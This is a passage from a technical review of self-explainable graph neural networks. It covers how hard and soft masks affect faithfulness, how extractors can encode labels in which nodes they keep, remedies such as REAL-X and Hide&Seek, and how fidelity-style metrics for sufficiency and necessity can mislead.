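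Azzolin, Longa and colleagues rounded the edge scores to 0 or 1 and trained with straight-through gradients. Early in training the scores are close to random, so rounding cuts the motif into arbitrary pieces. If a necessary edge rounds to 0, the classifier receives nothing through it. The gradient that should restore the edge is for a graph with unrounded scores, which the classifier never processed. A small update can also move a score across the rounding threshold and abruptly change the classifier's input.

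GSAT's penalty may make this worse because it pulls the scores of irrelevant edges toward r, so rounding keeps those edges if r is above the threshold and drops them if r is below it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues don't test this explanation. They recommend more advanced methods for training with exact zeros, such as L2XGNN.

The collapse can be avoided with other training settings. With these, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy on the unfamiliar Motif2 graphs from 75% to 86%, but faithfulness fell from 58 to 42. On BaMS, GSAT remained 98% accurate while its faithfulness fell from 35 to 21. A hard mask can therefore work well for prediction and still give a less faithful explanation than the soft mask it replaced.

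### Averaging masks and averaging predictions

Another way to get real zeros is to treat the scores as probabilities and draw subgraphs from them. An edge with a score of 0.5 is then present in half the draws and completely absent from the rest. The model's prediction should be the average of the classifier's outputs over all the possible draws. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this average the subgraph multilinear extension. If edge e has score pₑ and g is the classifier, it is

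F = Σ g(R) · Π pₑ (for edges in R) · Π (1 − pₑ) (for edges not in R),

where the sum runs over every subgraph R. A graph with m edges has 2ᵐ of them, so most models run the classifier once on the soft mask, which is the average of all the subgraphs. But the output for the average subgraph generally differs from the average of the outputs.

A graph with two nodes shows the difference. Node 1 has the value 1, node 2 has the value 0, and the edge between them has a score of 0.5. In each round, every node replaces its value with the value it receives from its neighbour. The output is node 1's value after two rounds.

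- If the draw keeps the edge, the 1 travels to node 2 and back, and the output is 1.
- If the draw drops the edge, nothing arrives, and the output is 0.
- The average over the two equally likely draws is 0.5.
- With the soft mask, the edge halves the value on each trip, and the output is 0.25.

A classifier that required at least 0.4 for "positive" would label the averaged output and the soft mask's output differently. With only one round, the two outputs would be equal because the message would cross the edge once. Crossing two *different* edges also causes no gap in a linear network like this one, because the chance of drawing both is the product of their scores, which is also the weight under the soft mask.

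Even on a path of three nodes, a soft node mask can give a message a weight that differs from the chance of keeping all the nodes on the path. If each bond's weight is the product of the scores at its ends, the middle node's score counts twice. With all three scores at 0.5, a message along the path has a weight of 0.0625, while the chance of keeping all three nodes is 0.125. The nonlinear steps in real networks add further discrepancies.

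Chen and colleagues argue that this mismatch gives the extractor misleading feedback during training and weakens the link between mask and prediction. To test that link, they replaced the learned scores with random ones that had the same average and spread before the sigmoid, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's predictions changed a third to a half as much as those of a model that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. GSAT's classifier was thus less sensitive to which edges had high scores.

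### What GMT repairs

Their remedy, Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), has two versions. GMT-lin applies the soft mask in only one round of message passing, so that no message is scaled twice. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't keep dropped nodes out. Chen and colleagues apply the mask in the first round, so the later rounds use the whole graph at full strength. In the nitro example, carbon 3's vector would reach the nitrogen unweakened in the second round.

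GMT-sam draws several subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs. An edge missing from a draw carries no messages in that draw. More draws give a closer approximation, but they also make it easier for training to give every edge the same score r, which reduces GSAT's penalty to zero. Chen and colleagues switched to training with a single draw per graph when they noticed performance suffering.

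On Spurious-Motif, the dataset with misleading bases, GMT-sam ranked the motif's edges better than GSAT did. With the same underlying GNN, GMT-sam scored 85.5 and GSAT scored 74.5 at b = 0.5. At b = 0.9, GMT-sam scored 73.5 and GSAT scored 65.3. GMT-sam also predicted more accurately at b = 0.5, with 60% accuracy compared with 47% for GSAT.

The gain in accuracy came from a second stage of training. Running the classifier on many subgraphs is slow, so after the first stage Chen and colleagues freeze the extractor and train a new classifier. Before this step, GMT-sam was also only 47% accurate. Retraining GSAT's classifier the same way made almost no difference, which suggests that GMT-sam's extractor had learned better scores.

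But the new classifier makes its predictions in one pass over a soft mask, so carbon 3 would again reach the nitrogen with a small weight, as it did at the start of this section. GMT uses real subgraphs to train the extractor, but in the model the user receives, dropped nodes can still influence the prediction through their soft scores. GMT's better ranking of the motif's edges is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't establish that the final classifier ignores the rest of the graph.

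### The extractor still reads everything

Even without these leaks, carbon 3 could change the prediction because the extractor uses it to score the other atoms.

After two rounds in the extractor, each oxygen's vector is (1, 2, 3), and the 1 comes from carbon 3. If a nitrogen replaces that carbon, the vector becomes (0, 3, 3). The molecule still contains a nitro group, so the correct label is still "positive". But if the change lowers one oxygen's score from 0.52 to 0.48, a hard mask drops that oxygen. The classifier then outputs "negative", which is correct for the subgraph it receives because that subgraph no longer contains a complete nitro group.

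With a soft mask, a shift in score from 0.52 to 0.48 would hardly matter, but rounding turns such small changes into large changes in R. This may be part of why hard scores sometimes lowered GSAT's faithfulness.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues conclude that designers also need to make the extractor stable when irrelevant parts of the graph change. They suggest contrastive learning, adversarial training or training on altered graphs, but leave designing such models to future work. Changing the classifier is not enough, because only training can teach the extractor to keep the same nodes when a dropped node changes.

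## When the choice of nodes gives away the answer

If the nodes an extractor keeps depend on the nodes it drops, its choice carries information about the dropped part of the graph. In the extreme case, called label encoding, the extractor computes the answer from the whole graph and keeps a node that it uses to signal that answer, so the classifier only has to recognise the node. The previous section's safeguards on the classifier don't prevent this.

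### Red, blue, green and violet nodes

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built a dataset called RBGV in which label encoding is easy to recognise. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so their presence gives no information about the label.

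Suppose the two parts of the model compute the following:

- e(G) = the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and the green node otherwise;
- g(R) = "positive" if R is the violet node, and "negative" if R is the green node.

In a graph with three red and five blue nodes, the extractor keeps the violet node and the classifier outputs "positive". If we delete two blue nodes, leaving three red and three blue, the extractor keeps the green node and the classifier outputs "negative". The model classifies every graph correctly. But the user sees a violet node highlighted in every positive graph and a green node in every negative one, and might conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. The explanations don't show that the model compares red with blue.

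The extractor has to get the colour counts to the green and violet nodes. An isolated node receives no messages, so in a GNN that only passes messages along edges, the green node would have the same score in every graph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues used a type of GNN in which every node also receives the sum of all the node vectors in each round, much like the virtual node in the previous section. For the graph above, the sum is (3, 5, 1, 1), in the order red, blue, green, violet. A small network can compare the first two entries when it scores the green and violet nodes.

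### Why the training loss allows it

The same researchers prove that this model is as good as any other by the standards of several common training losses. They define an anchor set as a collection of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. The green and violet nodes are an anchor set. The theorem assumes that

- a fixed rule determines each graph's label, with no noise,
- the extractor's scores are hard,
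- R contains at least one node,
- the data have an anchor set.

φ(G) is the true label of G, and z_y is the anchor node assigned to label y. The extractor e(G) = z_φ(G) and the classifier g(z_y) = y together reach the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, SMGNN, CAL, GMT-lin and LRI, which has the same objective as GSAT.

For the models with a size or information penalty, the proof is short. Every prediction is correct and fully confident, so the label loss is zero. The penalty grows with the number of nodes kept, and R can't have fewer than one. The researchers gave SMGNN's size penalty a weight of 0.4 for this dataset. In the ten-node graph with three red and five blue nodes, the penalty is therefore 0.04 for highlighting only the violet node and 0.20 for highlighting all five blue nodes. The classifier is also easy to learn, since a single linear layer can separate green nodes from violet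 ones.

The 2025 theorem on minimal explanations assumes a classifier that follows the true rule, so it does not apply to this model. Such a classifier would label a lone violet node "negative" because there is no blue majority, but the classifier here labels it "positive".

On RBGV, label encoding only matches the loss of a more reasonable solution. A single blue node has a blue majority of one to zero, so a classifier that followed the true rule could label it "positive" with the same loss as the violet node. When the real evidence is larger, encoding can have a strictly lower loss. An extended version of the theorem allows anchors to be subgraphs and doesn't require each anchor to appear in every graph. Each graph must contain at least one anchor assigned to its own label, and no anchor can be assigned to two labels. If no anchor is larger than the real evidence for its label, encoding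 has a loss at least as low as highlighting that evidence.

The nitro task meets these conditions if every molecule in the data contains a carbon. The extractor can keep one oxygen when the molecule has a nitro group and one carbon when it doesn't. Propanol also contains an oxygen, but it has no nitro group, so the extractor keeps one of its carbons and the classifier correctly outputs "negative". With the GSAT settings used earlier for 1-nitropropane, the penalty is 0.14 for keeping one oxygen and 0.42 for keeping the whole nitro group, so the encoding model has the lower loss. A chemist might also find the highlighted oxygen a plausible explanation.

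The code itself is arbitrary. Let π be any reordering of the labels. Then the model

e_π(G) = z_π(φ(G)), g_π(z_y) = π⁻¹(y)

makes the same predictions at the same loss. With two labels, this means that the extractor keeps green for positive graphs and violet for negative ones, and the classifier reverses its interpretation. With ten digits and ten anchor nodes there are 3,628,800 equally good codes. Two training runs on the same data could therefore give opposite explanations for the same label, and both could be optimal.

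### Full stops and commas

Researchers had met this problem in text several years earlier. Some text classifiers consist of a generator that selects words, called the rationale, and a predictor that labels the text from those words alone. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a failure they call degeneration. In their example, the generator keeps only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1, so the predictor can recover the label from the word's position, whatever the word means. A generator could also signal the label by keeping a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones.

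Yu and colleagues also found that a sensible change can make degeneration worse. Generators sometimes selected poor rationales because they didn't have access to the outcome they were supposed to justify, so the researchers gave the generator a predicted label as an extra input. The generator then no longer had to infer the label before encoding it. For a negative review of a cloudy beer that "looks pretty gross", the modified model kept a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice.

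Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words the generator drops. The generator is trained to make this difficult. If Lₚ is the predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's, the generator pays an additional penalty of

max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0),

where h is a chosen margin. Suppose h is 0.5. If the generator keeps only a comma, all the words about the beer remain in the complement, so both losses might be 0.1 and the penalty is 0.5. If the generator keeps the informative words, L_c might rise to 0.69, which is the loss for a 50–50 guess, and the penalty is 0. With the third network, the rationale for the same beer review included "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Yu and colleagues prove that their training objective is lowest for a rationale that is short, sufficient to predict the label, and leaves much less information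 about the label in the rest of the text.

### One pixel out of 784

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case of encoding. They studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together, including INVASE and L2X (which predates the similarly named L2XGNN). When they limited L2X to one of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, it was still 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about the digit, so the predictor must have been using the pixel's location.

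To confirm this, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly removed pixels. Because the removal didn't depend on the digit, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from which pixels were kept. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, it was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

Encoding the prediction in the choice of features is provably optimal in two situations. In the first, the features determine the label exactly and there are at least as many features as classes. If the penalty grows with each feature selected, the best selector then keeps at most one feature. In an image of 784 pixels, the choice of one pixel can distinguish 784 classes, and choosing no pixel can stand for one more. In the second situation, the labels are uncertain, and the selector can encode probabilities by using each pattern of selected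 pixels to stand for a different set of probabilities. Selecting two of the 784 pixels allows more than 300,000 patterns.

In the other situation, a feature determines only which other features matter. The paper's example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Cardiac imaging helps predict whether a patient will die if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray might be more useful if it is normal. A selector can keep the imaging result for the first group and the X-ray for the second. Because the type of test the predictor receives indicates the patient's group, the selector can drop troponin and reduce its penalty. The explanation then omits a feature that mattered for every patient. Similarly, in the carbon-counting model from the first section, chain length determines which atoms the model keeps but never appears in the explanation.

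Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, like the evaluator. The selector then learns to choose features from which this predictor can give the right answer. Encoding the answer in the selection doesn't help, because the predictor never learned to interpret such a code. The table compares REAL-X with joint methods on the digits. BASE-X is REAL-X with the selector and predictor trained together, so comparing the two isolates the effect of separate training.

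| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

BASE-X sometimes encoded the digits 1 and 7 by keeping only a few pixels or none. In a test with chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08 out of 4. This is evidence that the selected regions were useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't establish what the model relied on.

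The evaluator detects arbitrary codes but can miss codes made of words associated with the label. Hsia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took the label a model had predicted for a film review and picked words that tend to occur with that label. They used nothing else from the model, so the words couldn't reflect how it had reached its answer. But the evaluator predicted the label well enough from 10 to 100 of these words that the selections passed as genuine. A second method, which searched for words that made the evaluator predict the desired label, also passed once it used 50 words. Training a separate predictor therefore ensures that the kept features are evidence for the label, but not that they are the evidence the selector used.

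### Features that only act as a switch

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extended the analysis to what they call switch features. All that matters about a switch feature is which side of some boundary its value falls on. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or higher. Temperature matters every day, so a good explanation should always include it.

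Many methods replace a dropped feature with zero. The selector can then drop temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero in the temperature slot means "warm". The predictions stay the same, but the explanations for warm days omit temperature. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this lowers the usual training loss whenever a feature matters only through the range it falls in. If the penalty is λ for each selected feature and a fraction q of days are warm, the loss falls by λq on average. Unlike the proofs by Jethani and colleagues, theirs doesn't limit the number of classes or require each branch to use a different set of features, and it covers models that predict a number.

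The selector can leave out the most common range, so it can omit the feature at least as often as that range occurs. If 70% of days are warm, explanations can omit temperature on 70% of days with no loss of accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues stress that training won't necessarily reach this rate, and that other codes might omit the feature even more often.

In their experiments, the switch feature was equally likely to be positive or negative, so a jointly trained selector could omit it half the time. INVASE identified it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Jethani and colleagues had used the same kind of data, and their proof implied that an optimal selector would never keep the switch feature. In their tests, INVASE kept it in 38% to 47% of cases, which they attributed to incomplete training. The newer theory fits these figures better, because a selector that omits the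 feature on one side of the boundary keeps it about half the time. But when Ellinson and colleagues made the features slightly correlated, INVASE identified the switch feature only 6% of the time in a single set of runs, so training can also produce codes that don't keep the feature half the time.

Their own method, also called Hide&Seek, trains the selector and predictor together but replaces dropped features with random values instead of zeros. For feature j with mask value mⱼ between 0 and 1, the predictor receives

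zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the real value and x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that feature takes in the data. A dropped temperature might come out as 14°C or 26°C, either of which could be a real reading, so the predictor can't tell that it was dropped.

Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases, but Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and run, while REAL-X took 76. Hide&Seek's accuracy in identifying the switch stayed above 99% even when features were strongly correlated. It did less well on real credit-card data with synthetic labels. In the three tasks with a switch, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

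The proof that Hide&Seek prevents encoding covers a stricter design than the one tested. The proof requires masks of only zeros and ones, and replacement values drawn to fit the features that the selector kept. The tested version uses soft masks and draws each replacement value independently. A predictor could therefore learn to recognise unrealistic combinations, such as high hot chocolate sales on a 35°C day, though the experiments found no sign of this.

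### How often ordinary training leads to encoding

These theorems show that encoding *can* minimise a loss, not that training will find it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues looked for encoding in GNNs they trained in the usual way, without steering the explanations. They used RBGV and three other datasets: handwritten digits converted to graphs of small image patches, MUTAG, and sentences with one isolated comma and one isolated full stop added. They applied a new test of sufficiency, described in the next section, which rejects an explanation if restoring only some of the dropped nodes and edges changes the prediction. The descriptions of what each model kept come from individual training runs.

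| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | About one red node if negative, one blue node if positive |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node if negative, about one blue node if positive |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | The green and violet nodes if negative, nothing if positive |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
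| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Scattered atoms, often carbon and nitrogen |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Scattered atoms, often carbon and hydrogen |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation if negative, often filler words if positive |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

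DIR's accuracy on the digits and MUTAG was too low for its explanations to be worth testing.

SMGNN's result on RBGV is the clearest case of encoding. In the run described, it gave every node in a positive graph a score of zero, so its classifier could only distinguish an empty subgraph from a non-empty one. BASE-X used the same code for some digits. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that R isn't empty.

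The other rejections are harder to interpret, because an explanation can leave out something important without encoding the label. When GSAT keeps one blue node on RBGV, the remaining nodes still have scores of around 0.3, so the classifier may be able to compare the colours itself through the soft mask. SMGNN's scores on the digits and MUTAG sometimes all fell close to zero, so to get an explanation the researchers rescaled the scores within each graph, which exaggerates tiny differences, and then applied a threshold of 0.5. SMGNN's digit explanations clearly fail to show what the model relied on, since they highlight background while the model is 86.8% accurate. But we can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the information reached the classifier through the choice of nodes or through weak signals from the digit.

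The settings also favoured small explanations. For SMGNN, the researchers multiplied the weight of the size penalty by 100 on the digits (from 0.01 to 1) and MUTAG (from 0.001 to 0.1). They reduced the fraction of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on RBGV, and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. They didn't change SMGNN's settings on the sentences, where only 4.3% of its explanations were rejected. Strong penalties can't fully explain the rejections, though, because the researchers used GSAT's ordinary settings throughout and the test still rejected most of its explanations on RBGV and MUTAG.

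GSAT did well on both the digits and the sentences, but for different reasons. On the digits, it found roughly the part of the image that a person would point to. It ranked the digit's patches above the background with a score of 82.5, where 50 is chance and SMGNN scored 43.2. On the sentences, it gave almost all the nodes scores close to 1, so the explanation was the entire sentence, which passes any test of sufficiency.

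Azzolin, Teso and colleagues answer the objection about frequency by arguing that the theorem only gives conditions under which encoding is possible, so GSAT's success on the digits is consistent with it. They add that the randomness of training can lead a model to a better solution. I think this is right, and it limits what we can infer from the table about models in general use. Seven of the ten combinations had rejection rates near or above 50%, but the researchers chose the penalties to produce small explanations, and they designed RBGV and altered the sentences to make a simple code available.

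The theorem still matters because it means that low loss and high accuracy don't make encoding less likely, so a developer has to check each trained model separately. Encoding may even make training easier. When the researchers deliberately trained DIR to encode digits in the choice of background patches, its accuracy rose from 42% to 95%.

### Applying the remedies to graphs

None of the remedies from text, images and tables transfers easily to graphs. In the graph with three red and five blue nodes, a complement predictor of the kind Yu and colleagues proposed would make the violet node a bad choice, because blue would still outnumber red among the dropped nodes. But the extractor could satisfy the predictor by keeping just two blue nodes, which leaves three of each colour in the complement. Adding the three red nodes back to those two blue ones would give a red majority, so the explanation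 still isn't sufficient in the strict sense.

The theorem covers CAL even though CAL already has a term that concerns the complement. CAL trains the complement's classifier to give equal probabilities to all the labels, which it can do by ignoring its input, whatever the complement contains. Yu and colleagues instead train theirs to predict the label as well as it can, so the generator has to remove information about the label from the complement. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues doubt that an adversary would be enough, and cite DIR's results from a similar design. This seems weak evidence, because DIR's objective doesn't penalise useful information left in the complement. Their concern that explanations would get larger is more convincing, because an extractor that must leave nothing useful behind will also keep redundant evidence and coincidental clues.

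Training the predictor separately on random selections of nodes, as in REAL-X, would also stop the green and violet code from working. Random selections keep the violet node equally often in positive and negative graphs, so the predictor would not learn to associate it with either label. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues object that deleting nodes at random can change a graph's true label, which would give the predictor contradictory training examples. If we keep each node of the example graph with probability one half, about 36% of the resulting graphs have no blue majority but are still labeled "positive".

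The objection is fair if the predictor has to apply the true rule to every fragment. But Jethani and colleagues train it to estimate how likely the *original* input is to have each label, and for a small fragment the right estimate is often uncertain. The extractor would have to keep enough nodes to make the answer reasonably clear, which is what we want from an explanation. Accuracy would probably be lower when explanations are small. A code like GSAT's, with one red or one blue node, might also still partly work, since a blue node is some evidence for a blue majority. Hsia and colleagues found this weakness in text.

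Random replacement, as in Hide&Seek, would need the stricter version to work on RBGV. Suppose the extractor keeps the violet node and the model gives every other node a random colour drawn from the colours in the data. The other isolated node will then usually turn red or blue. Because the two isolated nodes in a real graph are always green and violet, the classifier could tell which one the extractor had kept, and the code would still work. If the replacement colours had to fit the kept node, the other isolated node would always be green, and the classifier could not tell which of the two the extractor had kept. Realistic replacements are much harder to draw for the rest of a molecule than for one coloured node, and Ellinson and colleagues tested their method on tables and images, not graphs.

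Some researchers working on text have suggested that the extractor and classifier share most of one network. GSAT already does this, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues cite its results on RBGV as evidence that sharing isn't enough.

They instead suggest training the whole model, including the extractor, to give the same answer when parts of the complement change. This would rule out the violet node, because removing two blue nodes changes the answer. To guarantee "positive" in the example graph, R would need at least four blue nodes. Such an explanation is a prime implicant and has the drawbacks described earlier.

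## How a retained subgraph is tested

Researchers test whether the retained subgraph R is sufficient for a prediction by changing the rest of the graph and running the model again, and whether it is necessary by changing R itself. The common tests differ mainly in what they delete, replace or weaken, and that choice often determines whether an explanation passes.

### What each test changes

The best-known pair is fidelity minus (Fid−) and fidelity plus (Fid+). Fid− deletes the whole complement and measures how much the output changes when the model receives R alone, so a low value is good. Fid+ deletes R and keeps the complement, so a high value is good. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define them through the probability p of the label:

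Fid− = average of p(G) − p(R)

Fid+ = average of p(G) − p(C).

Fidelity scores average the change in probability over a set of graphs, so rises and falls can cancel. If deleting the complement raises the probability by 0.3 on one graph and lowers it by 0.3 on another, Fid− for the pair is 0, the best possible value. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues avoid this by using the absolute value of each change.

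| Test | What it changes | Result that favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes all of C | Output barely changes |
| Fid+ | Deletes all of R | Output changes a lot |
| Robust Fid− | Deletes a random part of C's edges | Output barely changes |
| Robust Fid+ | Deletes a random part of R's edges | Output changes a lot |
| Probability of sufficiency | Deletes or weakens C | Same label |
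| Probability of necessity | Deletes or weakens R | Different label |
| Complement swap | Replaces C with another graph's complement | Output barely changes |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Randomises all the relevance scores | Output changes a lot |

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of graphs for which the model makes its original prediction from the explanation alone. The probability of necessity is the percentage for which removing the explanation changes the prediction. When the mask scores are soft, both tests multiply features by the scores, which weakens parts of the graph without deleting them.

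Unlike the other tests, counterfactual fidelity, which Chen, Bian and colleagues used to compare GSAT with GMT, leaves the graph unchanged. It doesn't rerun the extractor, so it can't detect an extractor that responds to dropped nodes. It also requires the scores, so an outside auditor who receives only the highlighted subgraph can't run it.

Metric names are not a reliable guide either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as starting from an empty graph and adding the highest-scoring elements one at a time, where a fast rise in the prediction is good. This is closer to a test of sufficiency, so two papers can report Fidelity+ scores that measure nearly opposite things.

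### A worked example

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.85 on R alone and 0.80 on the graph without R. Then

Fid− = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Fid+ = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

R alone almost reproduces the original output, which is evidence that it is sufficient. But R is hardly necessary, since the probability is still 0.80 without it. The complement might contain a second nitro group, or the model might give most graphs a probability of about 0.80 whatever they contain, in which case R raised it by only 0.05. Running the model on random fragments of the same size as R would help to distinguish these explanations. If the fragments also get about 0.80, the high probability for R alone is much weaker evidence that R is sufficient.

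The predicted label is "positive" all three times, so this graph counts as a success for the probability of sufficiency and a failure for the probability of necessity. *GraphFramEx* (Amara et al., 2022) introduced the characterization score, which with equal weights is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same formula. The score here is 0.18. A reader who saw only this score would probably conclude that the explanation was bad, and would not learn that R did well on sufficiency but badly on necessity.

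### Graphs unlike anything in training

Both fidelity tests assume that the output for a cut-up graph reflects what the model relied on in the whole one. Zheng and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. In MUTAG, the NO₂ group has two bonds, far fewer than a whole molecule. The off-distribution problem here is that a network trained on whole molecules may never have received a graph that small, so nothing in its training determines what it should output for one.

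If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when the model receives only the nitro group, the model may have relied on the deleted carbons, or the fragment may be too unlike the training data. Fid− is 0.50 in either case. Unfamiliar inputs can also make an explanation score better than it should. Deleting atoms from the middle of a molecule breaks it into pieces, and if the output falls because of the breakage, the deleted atoms get a high Fid+ even if the model did not rely on them.

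Self-explainable GNNs are less exposed to distribution shift in one respect, because their classifiers train on masked graphs. But the retained subgraph must first pass through the extractor, which has only scored whole graphs.

Retraining the model on fragments would make them part of its training data. Zheng and colleagues rule this out because they treat the model under test as a fixed black box. A retrained model could also rely on different atoms, in which case the test would no longer assess the model people use.

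Zheng and colleagues start from an ideal definition of an explanation. It should be small, and once we know that a graph contains it, the rest of the graph should give almost no further information about the model's output. Nobody can compute this directly for realistic data because there are too many possible graphs. A practical measure should at least rank explanations in the same order as the ideal definition, but Zheng and colleagues show that the usual fidelity measures often don't.

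The robust versions of Fid− and Fid+ delete only a random part of the complement or of R, respectively, so the altered graphs stay closer to the originals. Each test averages over many draws. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues implement robust Fid− by deleting each edge of the complement with probability 0.9, and robust Fid+ by deleting each edge of R with probability 0.1, keeping all the nodes in both cases.

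These settings strongly affect the scores. Suppose R contains the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of 1-nitropropane, and losing either one lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.05. Fid+ is then 0.90. Robust Fid+ leaves both bonds in place in 81% of draws, so the probability drops only in the other 19%, and the average is 0.19 × 0.90 = 0.17. That is the highest robust Fid+ this explanation can get, although it would look poor next to an ordinary Fid+.

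The robust versions reduce the off-distribution problem but don't remove it. A molecular graph with a few random bonds missing still doesn't represent a real molecule, and the tests don't change node features. The evidence for them is also indirect. Zheng and colleagues found that the robust measures agree better with comparisons against known correct explanations, but such comparisons measure plausibility.

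*F-Fidelity* (2024), a later proposal by several of the same researchers, fine-tunes the model before testing it, so that altered inputs are closer to those it was trained on. The objection to retraining then applies again, though less strongly, because the fine-tuned model differs slightly from the one that made the original predictions.

### When the permitted changes reorder the models

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured how much sufficiency scores depend on the choice of changes. They scored explanations from LECI, GSAT and CIGA on Motif2 from 0 to 100, with higher values better. One version of the test swapped complements and deleted random edges from them, while the other only deleted edges.

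| Test graphs | Permitted changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Swaps and deletions | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Similar to training | Deletions only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Unfamiliar | Swaps and deletions | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| Unfamiliar | Deletions only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

On graphs similar to the training data, GSAT replaced LECI in first place when the swaps were dropped. On the unfamiliar graphs, dropping the swaps moved CIGA from first place to second. I wouldn't make too much of these changes, since the leaders are only a few points apart and scores vary about as much between training runs. On two other datasets, Motif-Size and the coloured digits, dropping the swaps never changed the order.

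Across the three datasets, the version of the test without swaps gave the higher score in all 18 pairs, by as much as 15 points. A company could therefore raise its reported scores by using that version, without changing its model.

Different tests use scales that aren't comparable, so 0.5 on one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 on another. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest choosing the test according to the stakes. If someone might feed the model adversarial inputs, the test should allow additions, deletions and changes to features. Deletions alone may be enough for a low-stakes use where only small disturbances are likely. An explanation that is strictly sufficient under the wider set of changes is also strictly sufficient under the narrower one, but the reverse need not hold.

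### Necessity tests that ignore padding

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that including irrelevant edges in an explanation does not lower its necessity score under Fid+, robust Fid+ or the probability of necessity, although it should.

For Fid+ the reason is simple. The test deletes all of R, so the edges that matter disappear whether R contains two edges or twenty, and deleting irrelevant ones as well makes no difference. Robust Fid+ has the same defect because it decides separately for each edge. If R has r relevant edges and the test deletes each edge with probability κ, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

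1 − (1 − κ)^r.

The formula doesn't include the number of irrelevant edges. With two relevant bonds and κ = 0.3, the chance is 0.51 for both the nitro group alone and the whole molecule.

Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges. Deleting one bond from R always removes a relevant one when R is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, but only 40% of the time when R is all five bonds of 1-nitropropane. Deleting two of those five bonds removes at least one relevant bond 70% of the time.

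The number of deletions must not grow with R, or the padding will again have no effect on the result. It shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. Suppose R has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes from R a tenth as many edges as the graph contains. In a graph of ten edges, it deletes one edge of R, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph of twenty, it deletes both and always removes the relevant one, although R is the same. The number of deletions is therefore set as a share of the average number of edges per graph in the dataset.

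They compared the two approaches on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges:

| Necessity test | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed number of deletions | 54 | 34 |

The bloated explanation scored slightly higher than the smaller one on Robust Fid+, but clearly lower on the test that deletes a fixed number of edges. The size of the gap depends on that number, which the researchers set to 30% of the average number of edges. This removes roughly all the edges in the smaller explanation but only about a third of those in the larger one.

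Deleting very few edges at a time also has a drawback. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, point out that a nitro group can contribute more as a whole than its bonds do separately, so methods that disturb one edge at a time can misjudge it. In the extreme case of the molecule with two nitro groups, no single deletion changes the label.

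### Testing the tests

Researchers had mostly validated faithfulness measures by comparing them with annotated explanations, or by making explanations gradually more random and checking that the scores got worse. Neither method shows whether a measure will reject an explanation that is definitely unfaithful.

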